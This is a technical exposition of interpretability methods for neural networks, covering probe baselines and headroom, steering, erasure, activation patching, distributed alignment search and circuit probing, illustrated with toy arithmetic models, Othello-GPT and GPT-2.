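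A model may compute squares even when selectivity is low, because it might compute b² and keep b as well. High selectivity can be uninformative when the target depends on two tokens. If the control for a + b gives every pair a random label, no probe can predict the label of a new pair, so any success on a + b would look selective. A fairer control is another rule of the same type that the task doesn't need, such as a + 2b modulo 113.

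Regression on the raw inputs shows what a probe can predict without the model. The researcher writes each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's position and zeros everywhere else, and fits the probe to these vectors. Two numbers, a and b, take 226 inputs, and a linear probe on them can reproduce any function of a alone or b alone. For nonlinear probes the comparison depends more on the amount of data, because a large enough probe with enough examples could learn the whole task from the inputs.

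*Conditional probing* (2021) deals with a weakness in comparing two such scores. Suppose the target is x + y, where x and y are independent and have equal variance. The baseline contains only x, and the activations contain only y. A probe on either gets an R² of 0.5, so the activations seem to add nothing. A probe that receives both gets an R² of 1. The method therefore trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and activations together, and reports the gain:

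```
gain = R²(baseline and activations) − R²(baseline)
```

The gain over a baseline excludes information that was already in the baseline. The inventors of this measure applied it to language models, using the word embedding layer as the baseline, and Garg recounts that deeper layers added more than separate comparisons had suggested. The gain has no fixed scale, because a gain of 0.3 might be all that the data allow or only a small part of it.

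The five controls would give very different impressions of the probe that reads b² with 100% accuracy. These are the scores to expect if attention has brought recognisable copies of a and b to the answer position and the model has done nothing else:

| Control | Expected result | What one might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | about 2% | The 100% reflects something real |
| Untrained baseline, with even attention | about 51% | Training accounts for half of the score |
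| Control task with a random label for each b | about 100% | Memorising numbers is enough |
| Linear probe on one-hot inputs | 100% | The input is enough |
| Conditional probing on top of the one-hot inputs | no gain | The activations add nothing |

The figures come from the derivations above, not from an experiment. A researcher who ran only the first two controls could easily report that the model had learned to square b.

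### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In October 2026 Garg, an independent researcher, proposed placing every probe score between two reference points. The researcher first declares a restricted part of the input, O, that doesn't require the computation in question. The full input is I and the target is T:

```
floor    = 1 − (average variance of T that remains once O is known) / (variance of T)
ceiling  = 1 − (average variance of T that remains once I is known) / (variance of T)
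headroom = ceiling − floor

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the highest that any predictor could reach from the whole input. A model's activations depend only on its input, so no probe can exceed the ceiling except by chance. U is the fraction of the gap between the floor and the ceiling that the probe covers.

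A probe's score is evidence of something beyond O only if it exceeds the floor. It can fall below the floor, for example when the model has discarded part of O. In one of Garg's examples, probes on a model of gene activity in single cells had an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

In a toy task with an exact rule, the whole input determines the target, so the ceiling is 1. If the target is b² and O contains the token b, the floor is also 1. That leaves no headroom, so no probe score could show that the model squares b.

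### A transformer that combines studies

Garg's main test is a task in which the input doesn't fully determine the target. In a meta-analysis, a researcher combines several studies that estimate the same effect μ. Study i reports an estimate x_i and its sampling variance σ_i², which is large for small studies. The true effect also differs between studies, with a variance τ² that nobody reports:

```
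x_i  is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ_i² + τ²
w_i  = 1 / (σ_i² + τ²)
S₁   = sum of all w_i
```

The weight w_i is how much study i should count, and S₁ measures the total information in the studies. A transformer receives each x_i with log σ_i² and must predict μ. To weight the studies correctly, it has to infer τ² from the spread of the estimates.

The probe's target is log S₁. Garg declares the sampling variances as O, so the headroom is how much the estimates improve the prediction of log S₁ by revealing τ². He could calculate both reference points exactly because the rules that generate the data are known.

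He then moved the model to data in which sampling variance dominates. Its median share of the total variance rose from 0.31 to 0.71. These are the results for the largest of his five models, which has four blocks and about 794,000 parameters:

| | log S₁, original data | log S₁, shifted data | τ², original data | τ², shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
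| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The raw scores fall by more than a third on unfamiliar data, but the ceilings fall about as much, and U does not fall. The drop in raw scores is therefore not good evidence that the model's representation broke down. The small rise in U for log S₁ means little, since U varied by 0.06 to 0.08 between five training runs.

The headroom between the floor and the ceiling can shrink in two ways. First, the target may stop depending on the hidden quantity, τ². When σ² is 0.1, raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 cuts a study's weight from 10 to 1.7, but when σ² is 10, the weight only falls from 0.100 to 0.095. With σ² that large, a probe could predict the weights from the sampling variances alone, and the floor would rise towards the ceiling. Second, the data may no longer be informative about the hidden quantity, which lowers the ceiling.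 In this experiment the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.35, so most of the loss came from noisier evidence about τ².

Conditional probing alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion. The gain from adding the activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell by about half, so the ratio of gain to headroom stayed at 0.95.

That ratio is higher than the U of about 0.8 in the table because Garg used only linear probes for this comparison, including for the ceiling. The best linear predictor from his summary of the inputs reached an R² of 0.63, well below the exact ceiling of 0.82. Outside toy tasks, researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling, and underestimating it inflates U. It is best to compare values of U only when their reference points come from the same method.

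The model's prediction error rose twelvefold after the shift, to about twice that of an ideal estimator that is given τ², so a stable U also doesn't mean that the model still predicts well. Part of the gap between the model and the ideal estimator must arise because the model isn't given τ². The rest could come from later steps that make poor use of the information still in the activations.

### Othello without the flips

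In Othello the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. The floor is harder to choose, because a floor based on all the moves would also be 1. Garg instead gave his predictors three summaries of the moves, none of which tracked flipped discs. The first contains only the move number and the position of the square. The second adds whether the square was played in the last four moves, by which player, and how far it is from the latest move. The third adds whether the square has ever been played, by whom, and how long ago. This gives the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

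He used the released Othello-GPT model on 1,000 random games, with eight positions from each. Guessing the most common state gives 46%. The table shows each probe's accuracy and the share of the headroom it recovers above each floor:

| Target and probe | Accuracy | U above first floor | U above second floor | U above third floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 74% | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
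| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 89% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Mine/yours/empty, linear | 99% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The third baseline is 80% for black and white and 81% for the relative labels. Much of that comes from recognising empty squares, since the predictors were right only about 65% of the time on occupied squares. The linear probe for colour scores below this baseline, so knowing where discs were placed accounts for its whole score. The linear probe for relative colour closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. That gap is exactly what flipping adds, so the activations must contain the effect of the flips in linear form.

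Conditional probing leads to the same conclusion. Adding the activations to the third summary lowered a linear predictor's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for absolute colour and raised it by 18 points for relative colour.

The 45% for the nonlinear probe is almost certainly too low. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original study used, and describes his values as lower bounds. The nonlinear probes in *Emergent World Representations* reached 98.3%. If the two sets of games are comparable, that would be about 92% of the headroom above the same 80% floor.

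The floor also helps interpret the layer-by-layer scores of Hazineh and colleagues. After the first block, their linear probe for relative colour was right 90.8% of the time. Knowing only who placed each disc gives 81%, so the first block seems to supply about half of the accuracy that tracking flips can add. It might use rules of thumb, such as that a disc in a corner can't be flipped. Garg notes that including approximate rules for flips would raise the floor and lower U.

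Because U depends so much on the choice of O, he recommends stating O before looking at the scores and reporting several floors when no single choice is obvious. Comparing the raw scores is better when the headroom is small. In one case, a probe with 96% accuracy and a floor of 97% had a U of −0.24, although the two differed by only one percentage point.

Researchers can sometimes choose test data that lower the baseline score. Garg re-examined probes that predict whether a statement is true from the activations of a large language model. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a classifier that saw only fragments of the text reached 97% to 99% accuracy, so a good probe score on those statements means little. When he trained the classifier on them and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it was right 49% of the time. The published probes, trained and tested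 the same way, were right 97% of the time. In a toy model, the equivalent is to train a probe on some numbers and test it on others.

### Comparing training checkpoints

A model's own earlier checkpoints are another baseline, since they share the finished model's architecture and inputs. The checkpoint from before the first training step is the untrained model. If a target becomes decodable only late in training, a lookup that was possible from the start can't explain it. If a score starts high and stays there while the model's behaviour changes completely, as with b², it probably has little to do with what the model learned.

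*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* uses checkpoints in this way. The task is to predict the last token of a sentence from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. Each hidden symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below, down to the tokens at the lowest level. The test sentences have 27 tokens because every symbol in them expands into three.

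During training, the model's error falls in steps separated by long plateaus. The error on each plateau matches that of a predictor with limited knowledge of the grammar. On the first plateau, the model uses the last few tokens but can't tell whether they are a group of three or the end of one group followed by a group of two. To tell which, it has to recognise the preceding group. To reach later plateaus, it has to use hidden symbols that cover more of the sentence.

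This gives a specific prediction about which hidden symbol should become decodable at each stage. The study tested it with linear probes on one checkpoint per stage, fitting new probes each time:

| Stage | Training step | Hidden symbol that becomes decodable |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | |
| 1b | 16,384 | the symbol above tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | the symbol above tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | the symbol above tokens 1–9 |

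The order matches the prediction, which is stronger evidence than a single high score from the finished model. Anyone who attributes the scores to lookup alone would have to explain why three similar targets became available at three different times, each when the model's computation first required it.

Lookup could still contribute to the scores. Each of the first two symbols depends on three tokens, and attention may only have begun to collect those tokens at that stage. A linear probe on one-hot copies of the three tokens would give a floor. It should beat the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight symbols, but it probably wouldn't get them all right, because the grammar assigns groups of tokens to symbols at random. Each checkpoint is also 8 to 16 times as far into training as the one before, so the results can't show whether a symbol became decodable shortly before or shortly after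 the error fell.

Checkpoints are harder to compare between two models that learn at different speeds. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on facts, such as the value of an attribute, about 1,000 invented entities. One task was to name the entity with the highest or lowest value among three or more. One model gave only the answer, while the other first wrote out the values as a chain of thought. Both learned the facts about every entity, but the training questions compared only 90% of the entities, and the test questions used the rest.

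Pengmei and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the final answer from every layer at many points in training. In the answer-only model, the probes could not decode the answer from early layers, but their accuracy rose with depth and peaked near the output. In the chain-of-thought model, accuracy was high at every depth. The researchers conclude that the written values make the remaining problem much simpler.

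The two models need different baselines, however. The chain-of-thought model has the relevant values in its input when it gives the answer, while the other has to retrieve them from its weights. A probe on the raw tokens could therefore score higher for the chain-of-thought model, and without that baseline it is unclear how much of the high early accuracy comes from the model's layers. The probes also predict the answer itself, which both models were trained to produce, so they show where the answer becomes available but not which intermediate results led to it.

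Models that learn at different speeds are also hard to compare at the same training step. In one setting with three entities, the chain-of-thought model reached half of its final accuracy on new entities after about 16,000 steps, and the answer-only model after about 120,000. At step 50,000, only the first had largely learned the task, so a difference between their probe scores would mostly reflect how much of the task each had learned. It makes more sense to compare checkpoints at which the two models are equally accurate, but this is not always possible. In this setting, their fitted final accuracies were 94% and 60%.

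## Testing whether the model uses the quantity

A probe's score depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them. Two models can therefore have the same activations and probe scores but use different quantities.

In the two-bit example, the stream after the MLP is (a, b, c), where c = ReLU(a + b − 1). For two bits, c equals the product ab. The original model outputs the XOR, which it gets from a + b − 2c. Suppose a second model has exactly the same activations but outputs AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. It needs only c. Let each model answer 1 if the number it reads is above 1/2:

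| a | b | Activations | XOR model reads a + b − 2c | AND model reads c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe finds the XOR perfectly in both models, so probe scores can't show that the AND model ignores it. Here, the output weights would show whether the model uses the XOR. In a trained model with many layers, it is usually easier to change the activations and see how the output responds.

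### Steering and the choice of direction

Steering means adding a multiple of some direction to the activations and letting the model finish its run. Researchers often use the probe's own weights as the direction, which for the XOR are (1, 1, −2). Starting from the input (1, 1), here are three possible edits to the AND model:

| Edit | New activations | XOR reading | c | Answer of the AND model |
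|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add (1/3)(1, 1, −2) | (4/3, 4/3, 1/3) | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Add (1/6)(1, 1, −2) | (7/6, 7/6, 2/3) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Add (1/2)(1, 1, 0) | (3/2, 3/2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding (1/3)(1, 1, −2) changes the AND model's answer because it lowers c as well as changing the XOR reading. A researcher who tried only this edit would wrongly conclude that the model uses the XOR. Adding (1/2)(1, 1, 0) changes the XOR reading without changing c, and the answer stays the same. In the XOR model, all three edits change the answer from 0 to 1.

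The size of the edit matters too. Adding (1/3)(1, 1, −2) raises the XOR reading to 2, which no input produces. An edit half as large raises it to 1, the normal value when the bits differ, and doesn't change the AND model's answer.

Many directions change a probe's reading, and the probe's own weights may also change something else that the model uses. A better test direction changes the quantity in question and leaves alone the quantities that rival algorithms need. If w is the probe's weight vector and u is the weight vector of a probe for the rival quantity, subtracting the overlap gives such a direction:

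```
v = w − (w · u / u · u) · u

w = (1, 1, −2),  u = (0, 0, 1)   gives   v = (1, 1, 0)
```

The opposite test is also useful. Subtracting (1, 1, 1) from the activations for (1, 1) leaves the XOR reading at 0 but lowers c from 1 to 0. This changes the AND model's answer but not the XOR model's. These tests cover only the rivals that the researcher has thought of.

### Steering Othello-GPT

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues used linear probe directions to switch single discs to the other player on Othello-GPT's internal board. For each of 1,000 positions, they chose a disc and added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They then took the model's N most likely moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the errors, meaning illegal moves included and legal moves left out.

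They compared this with the method of *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which changes the activations by several steps of gradient descent until a nonlinear probe reports the desired board. These are the average numbers of errors:

| Change to the board | No intervention | Linear probe direction | Gradient edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a disc to the other player | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
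| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The model's list has as many moves as the correct one, so for every illegal move it includes, it leaves out a legal one. Any position with errors therefore has at least two, and an average of 0.10 errors per position means that at most 50 of the 1,000 positions had any.

A successful edit to Othello-GPT is much stronger evidence than a flipped answer in the AND model. The AND model has only two possible answers, so almost any damage could flip its answer. The edit to Othello-GPT has to produce the right set of moves for a different board, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

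The edit might still work partly through a related quantity. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted it for one of those discs, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so this direction also affects the predicted moves. If it overlaps with the "mine" and "yours" directions, steering along any one of them changes the others. Subtracting the overlap, as in the two-bit example, would help separate their effects.

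In 1,000 positions from late in the game, steering still left an average of only 0.11 errors, so the board must still affect the model's output. The model may also have another way to find legal moves at this stage, because they are often readable in an earlier layer than the complete board.

### Erasure

Another test is to erase the quantity from the activations instead of steering it to a new value. LEACE, a method from 2023, applies an affine map that changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can predict the quantity better with them than without them. If the quantity is a label, the average activation must be the same for every label. A drop in accuracy when the model finishes its run on the changed activations suggests that it used the quantity.

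Erasure gives the right result for the two-bit models. The XOR is uncorrelated with a and b and has a covariance of −1/8 with c, so the smallest sufficient change affects only c:

```
new c = c + (XOR − 1/2) / 2
```

| a | b | Old c | New c | a + b − 2 · (new c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The XOR model now reads 0.5 for every input, so it can't tell the inputs apart. The AND model still gets every answer right, because c is above 1/2 only when both bits are 1.

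Erasure can miss a quantity that the model uses if the researcher applies it too early. In the XOR model, the stream before the MLP holds only a and b. The XOR is uncorrelated with both, so erasing it there changes nothing, and the model still computes and uses it.

Erasure can also implicate a quantity that the model doesn't use. Lepori and colleagues found this in the model trained on (a² + b) mod 113, which has no need for b². Each nonzero value of b² belongs to two numbers, b and −b. Suppose the model represents b as a point on a circle, as in the modular-addition model. The points for b and −b have the same cosine and opposite sines:

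```
point for b:              (cos θ,  sin θ)
point for −b:             (cos θ, −sin θ)
average for this square:  (cos θ,  0)
```

To make these averages equal for all squares, erasure has to replace every cosine with the same number. Only the sine is left, and the circle collapses to a line. But to add b to a², the model needs both coordinates:

```
cos(w(a² + b)) = cos(wa²) · cos(wb) − sin(wa²) · sin(wb)
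```

Erasing b² therefore removes some of the information that identifies b, so the model fails even though it never used b². Lepori and colleagues point out that a linear probe can decode a² and b² from the identity of the two numbers, so erasing either square damages the input.

In the experiment, erasing b² lowered test accuracy throughout training, though by notably less at the end. Erasing a² reduced accuracy to nearly zero from the start, long before the model had learned the general rule.

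In the model trained on a² − b², erasing a² or −b² after the attention layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 1.8%. Erasing a + b or a − b still reduced it to about 35%, although linear probes couldn't decode either quantity at all, so some of the damage evidently comes from the erasure procedure. A useful control is to erase random labels of the same number and frequency, then measure how much further accuracy falls when you erase the real target.

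### Counterfactual embeddings

A counterfactual embedding is an activation vector that the researcher adjusts until a probe gives a chosen answer. Suppose a probe reads a² = 49 from the activations. The researcher freezes the probe, uses gradient descent to change the activations until the probe reads 9, and puts the changed activations back into the model. If the model uses the information that the probe found, it should answer as if a² were 9.

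Lepori and colleagues ran this test with nonlinear probes on their two-task model, which needs the remainders of a and b in task 1 and of a and c in task 2. They could always change what the probe predicted. When they changed a remainder that the current task needs, the model gave the expected new answer only 2% to 3% of the time. When they changed the remainder that the task doesn't need, the model should have kept its original answer, but did so only about 2% of the time.

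They conclude that these vectors act as adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has adjusted to make a classifier give a particular answer, often through changes unrelated to what the answer means. A probe learns from activations that real inputs produce, but a 128-dimensional space offers many other ways to raise one label's score, and few of them match how the model would represent the new value. A change that doesn't match alters the probe's prediction and also disrupts the calculation in the rest of the model.

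Linear probes had the same problem. In the a² − b² model, gradient descent changed the linear probe's prediction every time, even for a + b, which the probe couldn't decode from real activations. But for each of the four targets, the model gave the expected new answer at most 1% of the time.

The gradient edits in Othello-GPT follow the same idea and worked well, but the method failed here even for a² and −b², which other tests show the model uses. A failure is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a quantity, while a success is unlikely to be due to chance when there are many possible answers.

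### Patching and swapping part of an activation

Patching uses activations from a real run. The researcher runs the model on one input, the source, and saves an activation. They then run the model on another input, the base, and replace the activation in the same place with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards the source's answer, the saved activation carries information that the model uses to produce its answer.

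Researchers often learn little about a model's algorithm by patching a whole vector. In the one-block arithmetic models, everything that affects the answer passes through r_mid at the last position, so replacing that vector always produces the source's answer, whether the model uses squares or factors. To test whether the model uses a², the researcher has to replace only the part of the vector that represents a².

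Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for a single direction v of length 1:

```
new h = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) · v
```

This gives the base the source's value along v and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. Unlike steering, it doesn't require choosing a step size. In the two-bit example, swapping along (1, 1, −2) from the input (0, 1) into (1, 1) adds (1/6)(1, 1, −2), the smaller of the two edits along that direction. The AND model's answer correctly stays the same. However, the swapped vector is still a mixture that no real input produces, and c has fallen to 2/3, not far above the threshold.

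### Learning which part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the right directions by training on the effects of swaps. The researcher first has to write down a complete candidate algorithm. Suppose it is a² − b² modulo 113, the base is a = 7 and b = 5, and the source has a = 3. Testing for a² then works as follows:

1. Calculate the answer that the algorithm would give with a² taken from the source: 9 − 25 = −16, which is 97 modulo 113.
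2. Run the model on both inputs and multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them without changing any lengths.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and undo the rotation.
4. Let the model finish, and adjust the matrix to make 97 more likely.

When training on many pairs is finished, the researcher measures the share of swaps on new pairs that produce the predicted answer, called the interchange intervention accuracy. In the version that *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, describes, the researcher chooses k, the number of coordinates to use. The "boundless" version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number with a mask whose values lie between 0 and 1 during training and are rounded to 0 or 1 for evaluation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that the accuracy measure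 assumes separate intermediates have separate activations, which may not hold in real networks.

Lepori and colleagues used the boundless version on their arithmetic models:

| Model | Quantity | Swaps after attention that gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| a² − b² | a² | 98% |
| a² − b² | −b² | 99% |
| a² − b² | a + b | 1% |
| a² − b² | a − b | 1% |
| Two tasks, task 1 | a mod 29 | 93% |
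| Two tasks, task 1 | b mod 31 | 93% |
| Two tasks, task 2 | a mod 29 | 93% |
| Two tasks, task 2 | c mod 23 | 94% |

After the MLP, no swap worked more than 4% of the time. In the (a² + b) model, swaps of a² worked better as training went on, but swaps of b² never worked. DAS therefore gave the right result in the case where erasure failed.

The method can't test every quantity. Lepori and colleagues couldn't use it to test whether the model uses c in task 1, because no candidate algorithm for that task contains c, and so none predicts what a swap should do.

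### The subspace illusion

DAS searches for directions that control the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that it can find a direction that controls the output when swapped, even though the model does not use it in a normal run. Their simplest example is a linear network with one input x and three hidden units:

```
h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x
```

The network carries x to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with x but is not connected to the output. h₂ is connected to the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

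Take a base of x = 1, a source of x = 5, and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out h₃ entirely:

```
base:             (1, 0, 1)    output 1
source:           (5, 0, 5)    output 5
after the swap:   (3, 2, 1)    output 2 · 2 + 1 = 5
```

The swap gives exactly the source's answer, although h₃ still holds the base's value. The difference between the inputs comes from h₁, and the swap moves half of it into h₂. From there it reaches the output.

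This can easily happen inside an MLP. The hidden layer usually has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. In the one-block arithmetic models, 512 hidden units feed into 128 dimensions, so at least 384 directions of the hidden layer have no effect on the MLP's output. Any of them that varies with the input can serve as h₁.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a shop and John then gives a drink to someone. The right answer is the name that has occurred only once, here Mary. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. To measure its effect, they compared the model's scores for the right and wrong names before and after a swap. A decrease of 100% in the difference means that the model no longer prefers the right name on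 average:

| What they swapped | Decrease in the score difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in those units | 47% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 63.1% |

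When the part with no connection to the output is removed, the direction in the MLP loses most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which some of them had developed. They reject the word "illusion" and say these effects are facts about how networks distribute information over many units. They also regard the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the swap in the MLP changed at most 4.2% of predictions, compared with about 85% in their own work on the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that shifts the scores by half is important even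 if it rarely changes the final answer.

Wu and colleagues also apply the test to h₃, the unit that really does carry x in the three-unit network. Removing its disconnected part reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test seems to reject the correct direction. However, their calculation uses the shortened vector as it is, and the swap formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling it changes the result:

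| Direction | Output after the full swap | Without the disconnected part, not rescaled | Without the disconnected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The test accepts both directions with rescaling and rejects both without it. It can't distinguish them in this network because the output is a single number, so only one direction remains once the disconnected part is removed. The example therefore doesn't show that the test fails in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

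The result of swapping the whole MLP is harder to dispute. When all its hidden units came from the source, the model did not move towards the source's answer at all. Makelov and colleagues note that two parts of the MLP could carry the name order and cancel each other, so that swapping only one of them stops the cancellation. Even then, the MLP as a whole does not normally pass the name order on. A researcher who finds a promising direction inside a component should also swap the whole component and compare the effects.

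### Alignments that fit almost any algorithm

DAS uses an orthogonal matrix, which is a linear map, so it may miss quantities with nonlinear encodings. A more flexible map might capture them, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers will seem to describe the network perfectly.

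The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations then identify the input completely. A flexible enough map can recover which inputs the swapped parts came from, compute the answer the algorithm predicts, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. A powerful nonlinear probe can find a quantity by computing it itself, and the map can likewise run the whole algorithm itself.

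Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and has to decide whether either both the first two and the last two match or neither pair does. With nonlinear maps, over 80% of swaps gave the predicted answer even when the network had random weights. In the task with two names, 100% did for untrained language models, which can't do the task.

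The theorem only establishes that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. A map they trained on sentences with some names failed on sentences with other names. In a toy model, a researcher can likewise train the map on some numbers and test its swaps on the rest.

Requiring the map to be linear also helps. In the 410-million-parameter language model, linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy. In the a² − b² model of Lepori and colleagues, linear swaps worked for the squares but failed for a + b and a − b, so linear maps don't fit every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also found that even linear maps sometimes did better than the model. This suggests that they too can learn some of the task, so it is worth repeating the search on an untrained copy of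 the model, as with a probe.

They see no general answer to how flexible the map should be. They suggest using linear maps when researchers have good reason to think the model encodes a quantity linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Circuit probing and the removal of weights

The methods so far change activations, whereas circuit probing is used to find the weights that produce a quantity. Lepori and colleagues freeze the model and train a mask over the neurons of one attention layer or MLP. Each mask value can initially lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes it to 0 or 1.

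The mask's training objective rewards outputs that point in similar directions for inputs with the same label and in different directions for inputs with different labels. It also penalises the number of neurons the mask keeps. If the layer computes the target, training should produce a small circuit whose outputs fall into one group per label. To test whether the model needs this circuit, the researcher inverts the mask, which removes the circuit and keeps everything else.

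In the a² − b² model, removing the circuit for either square reduced accuracy from 100% to about 1%. For a + b and a − b, the method found no circuit. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because each circuit contained about 53% of the layer's parameters, and removing half of a layer at random might do as much damage. In GPT-2, the circuits were small enough that Lepori and colleagues could compare them with random sets of neurons of the same size, and removing those random sets did little harm.

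The two-task model allows a better test, because b matters only in task 1 and c only in task 2. These are the accuracies after removing each quantity, with circuit probing and with erasure:

| Removed quantity | Circuit removed: task 1 | Circuit removed: task 2 | Erasure: task 1 | Erasure: task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a mod 29, fitted on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| a mod 29, fitted on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
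| b mod 31, needed in task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| c mod 23, needed in task 2 | 48% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

Removing the circuit for a ruins both tasks, as expected. Removing the circuit for b ruins task 1 but leaves some ability to do task 2, and the reverse is true for c. Erasure ruins both tasks every time, so it can't show which task depends on which number.

The circuits are only partly separate. Without the circuit for b, the model gets most of task 2 wrong, although the task doesn't involve b. Lepori and colleagues had also found that the circuits for b and c overlap almost completely in one of the attention layer's two weight matrices. They removed weights only from the other matrix, where the circuits are mostly distinct. This makes a separation easier to show.

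Circuit probing can mislead in the (a² + b) model too. Removing the circuit it found for b² destroys the model's performance, just as erasure does. But that circuit scored little better than one that only recognises individual numbers, so it doesn't compute b², and removing it gives no evidence about whether the model uses b². Researchers should therefore check a circuit's score before interpreting the effect of removing it.

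The method also can't replace one value with another. It can show that the model needs certain weights, but not that changing a value would change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

### Training a model to represent the quantity

Another kind of test uses a probing result to predict what would help a model learn. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that were trained to multiply two four-digit numbers and had two layers with four attention heads each. The models write every number with its last digit first.

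Each digit of the answer depends on several products of digits and on a carry. The sum of these is the running sum:

```
running sum at digit k = (sum of a_i · b_j over all i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1
digit k                = last digit of the running sum
carry                  = running sum divided by 10, rounded down
```

For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 · 4 = 8, then 2 · 3 + 1 · 4 = 10, then 1 · 3 + 1 = 4. They give the digits 8, 0 and 4, or 408 in the usual order.

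With ordinary training, the model got less than 1% of the answers completely right, and a model with 12 layers did no better. The models learned the first few digits and the last one but never the middle digits, which depend on the most products. Bai and colleagues trained another model of the same small size, starting with examples that wrote out the intermediate steps and gradually removing these steps during training. This model got 100% of the answers right.

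They then trained linear probes to predict the running sum from r_mid in the second block. The probes' errors were much smaller in the successful model than in the failed model. This suggested that the failed model lacked the running sum, or at least the information from distant digits that the sum depends on.

To test this, Bai and colleagues trained a new model without any written steps and added a second objective. They attached a linear regression to the output of each of two attention heads in the second layer, and penalised the model when these regressions predicted the running sum badly:

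```
total loss = loss on the answer + λ · (squared error on the running sum)
```

The regressions have the same form as a linear probe, but the model's weights now change along with them. The new model got 99% of the answers right.

The result supports the diagnosis in a way that a probe score can't, because the extra objective should not have helped so much if the missing information had been unimportant or if two layers had been too few to use it. The result also shows that the architecture can learn the task without written steps.

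This result does not prove that the model trained with written steps uses the running sum, because the new model is a different network. Bai and colleagues found that the two models' attention patterns were similar but not identical. One head in the new model attends to all the necessary digits at once, which they had not seen in the other model.

The result also doesn't prove that the new model uses the running sum. The extra objective makes the sum decodable whether or not the model needs it for the answer. The objective may have helped mainly by training the attention heads to attend to distant digits, in which case another target that depends on the same digits might have worked just as well. Training with such a target would test that explanation.

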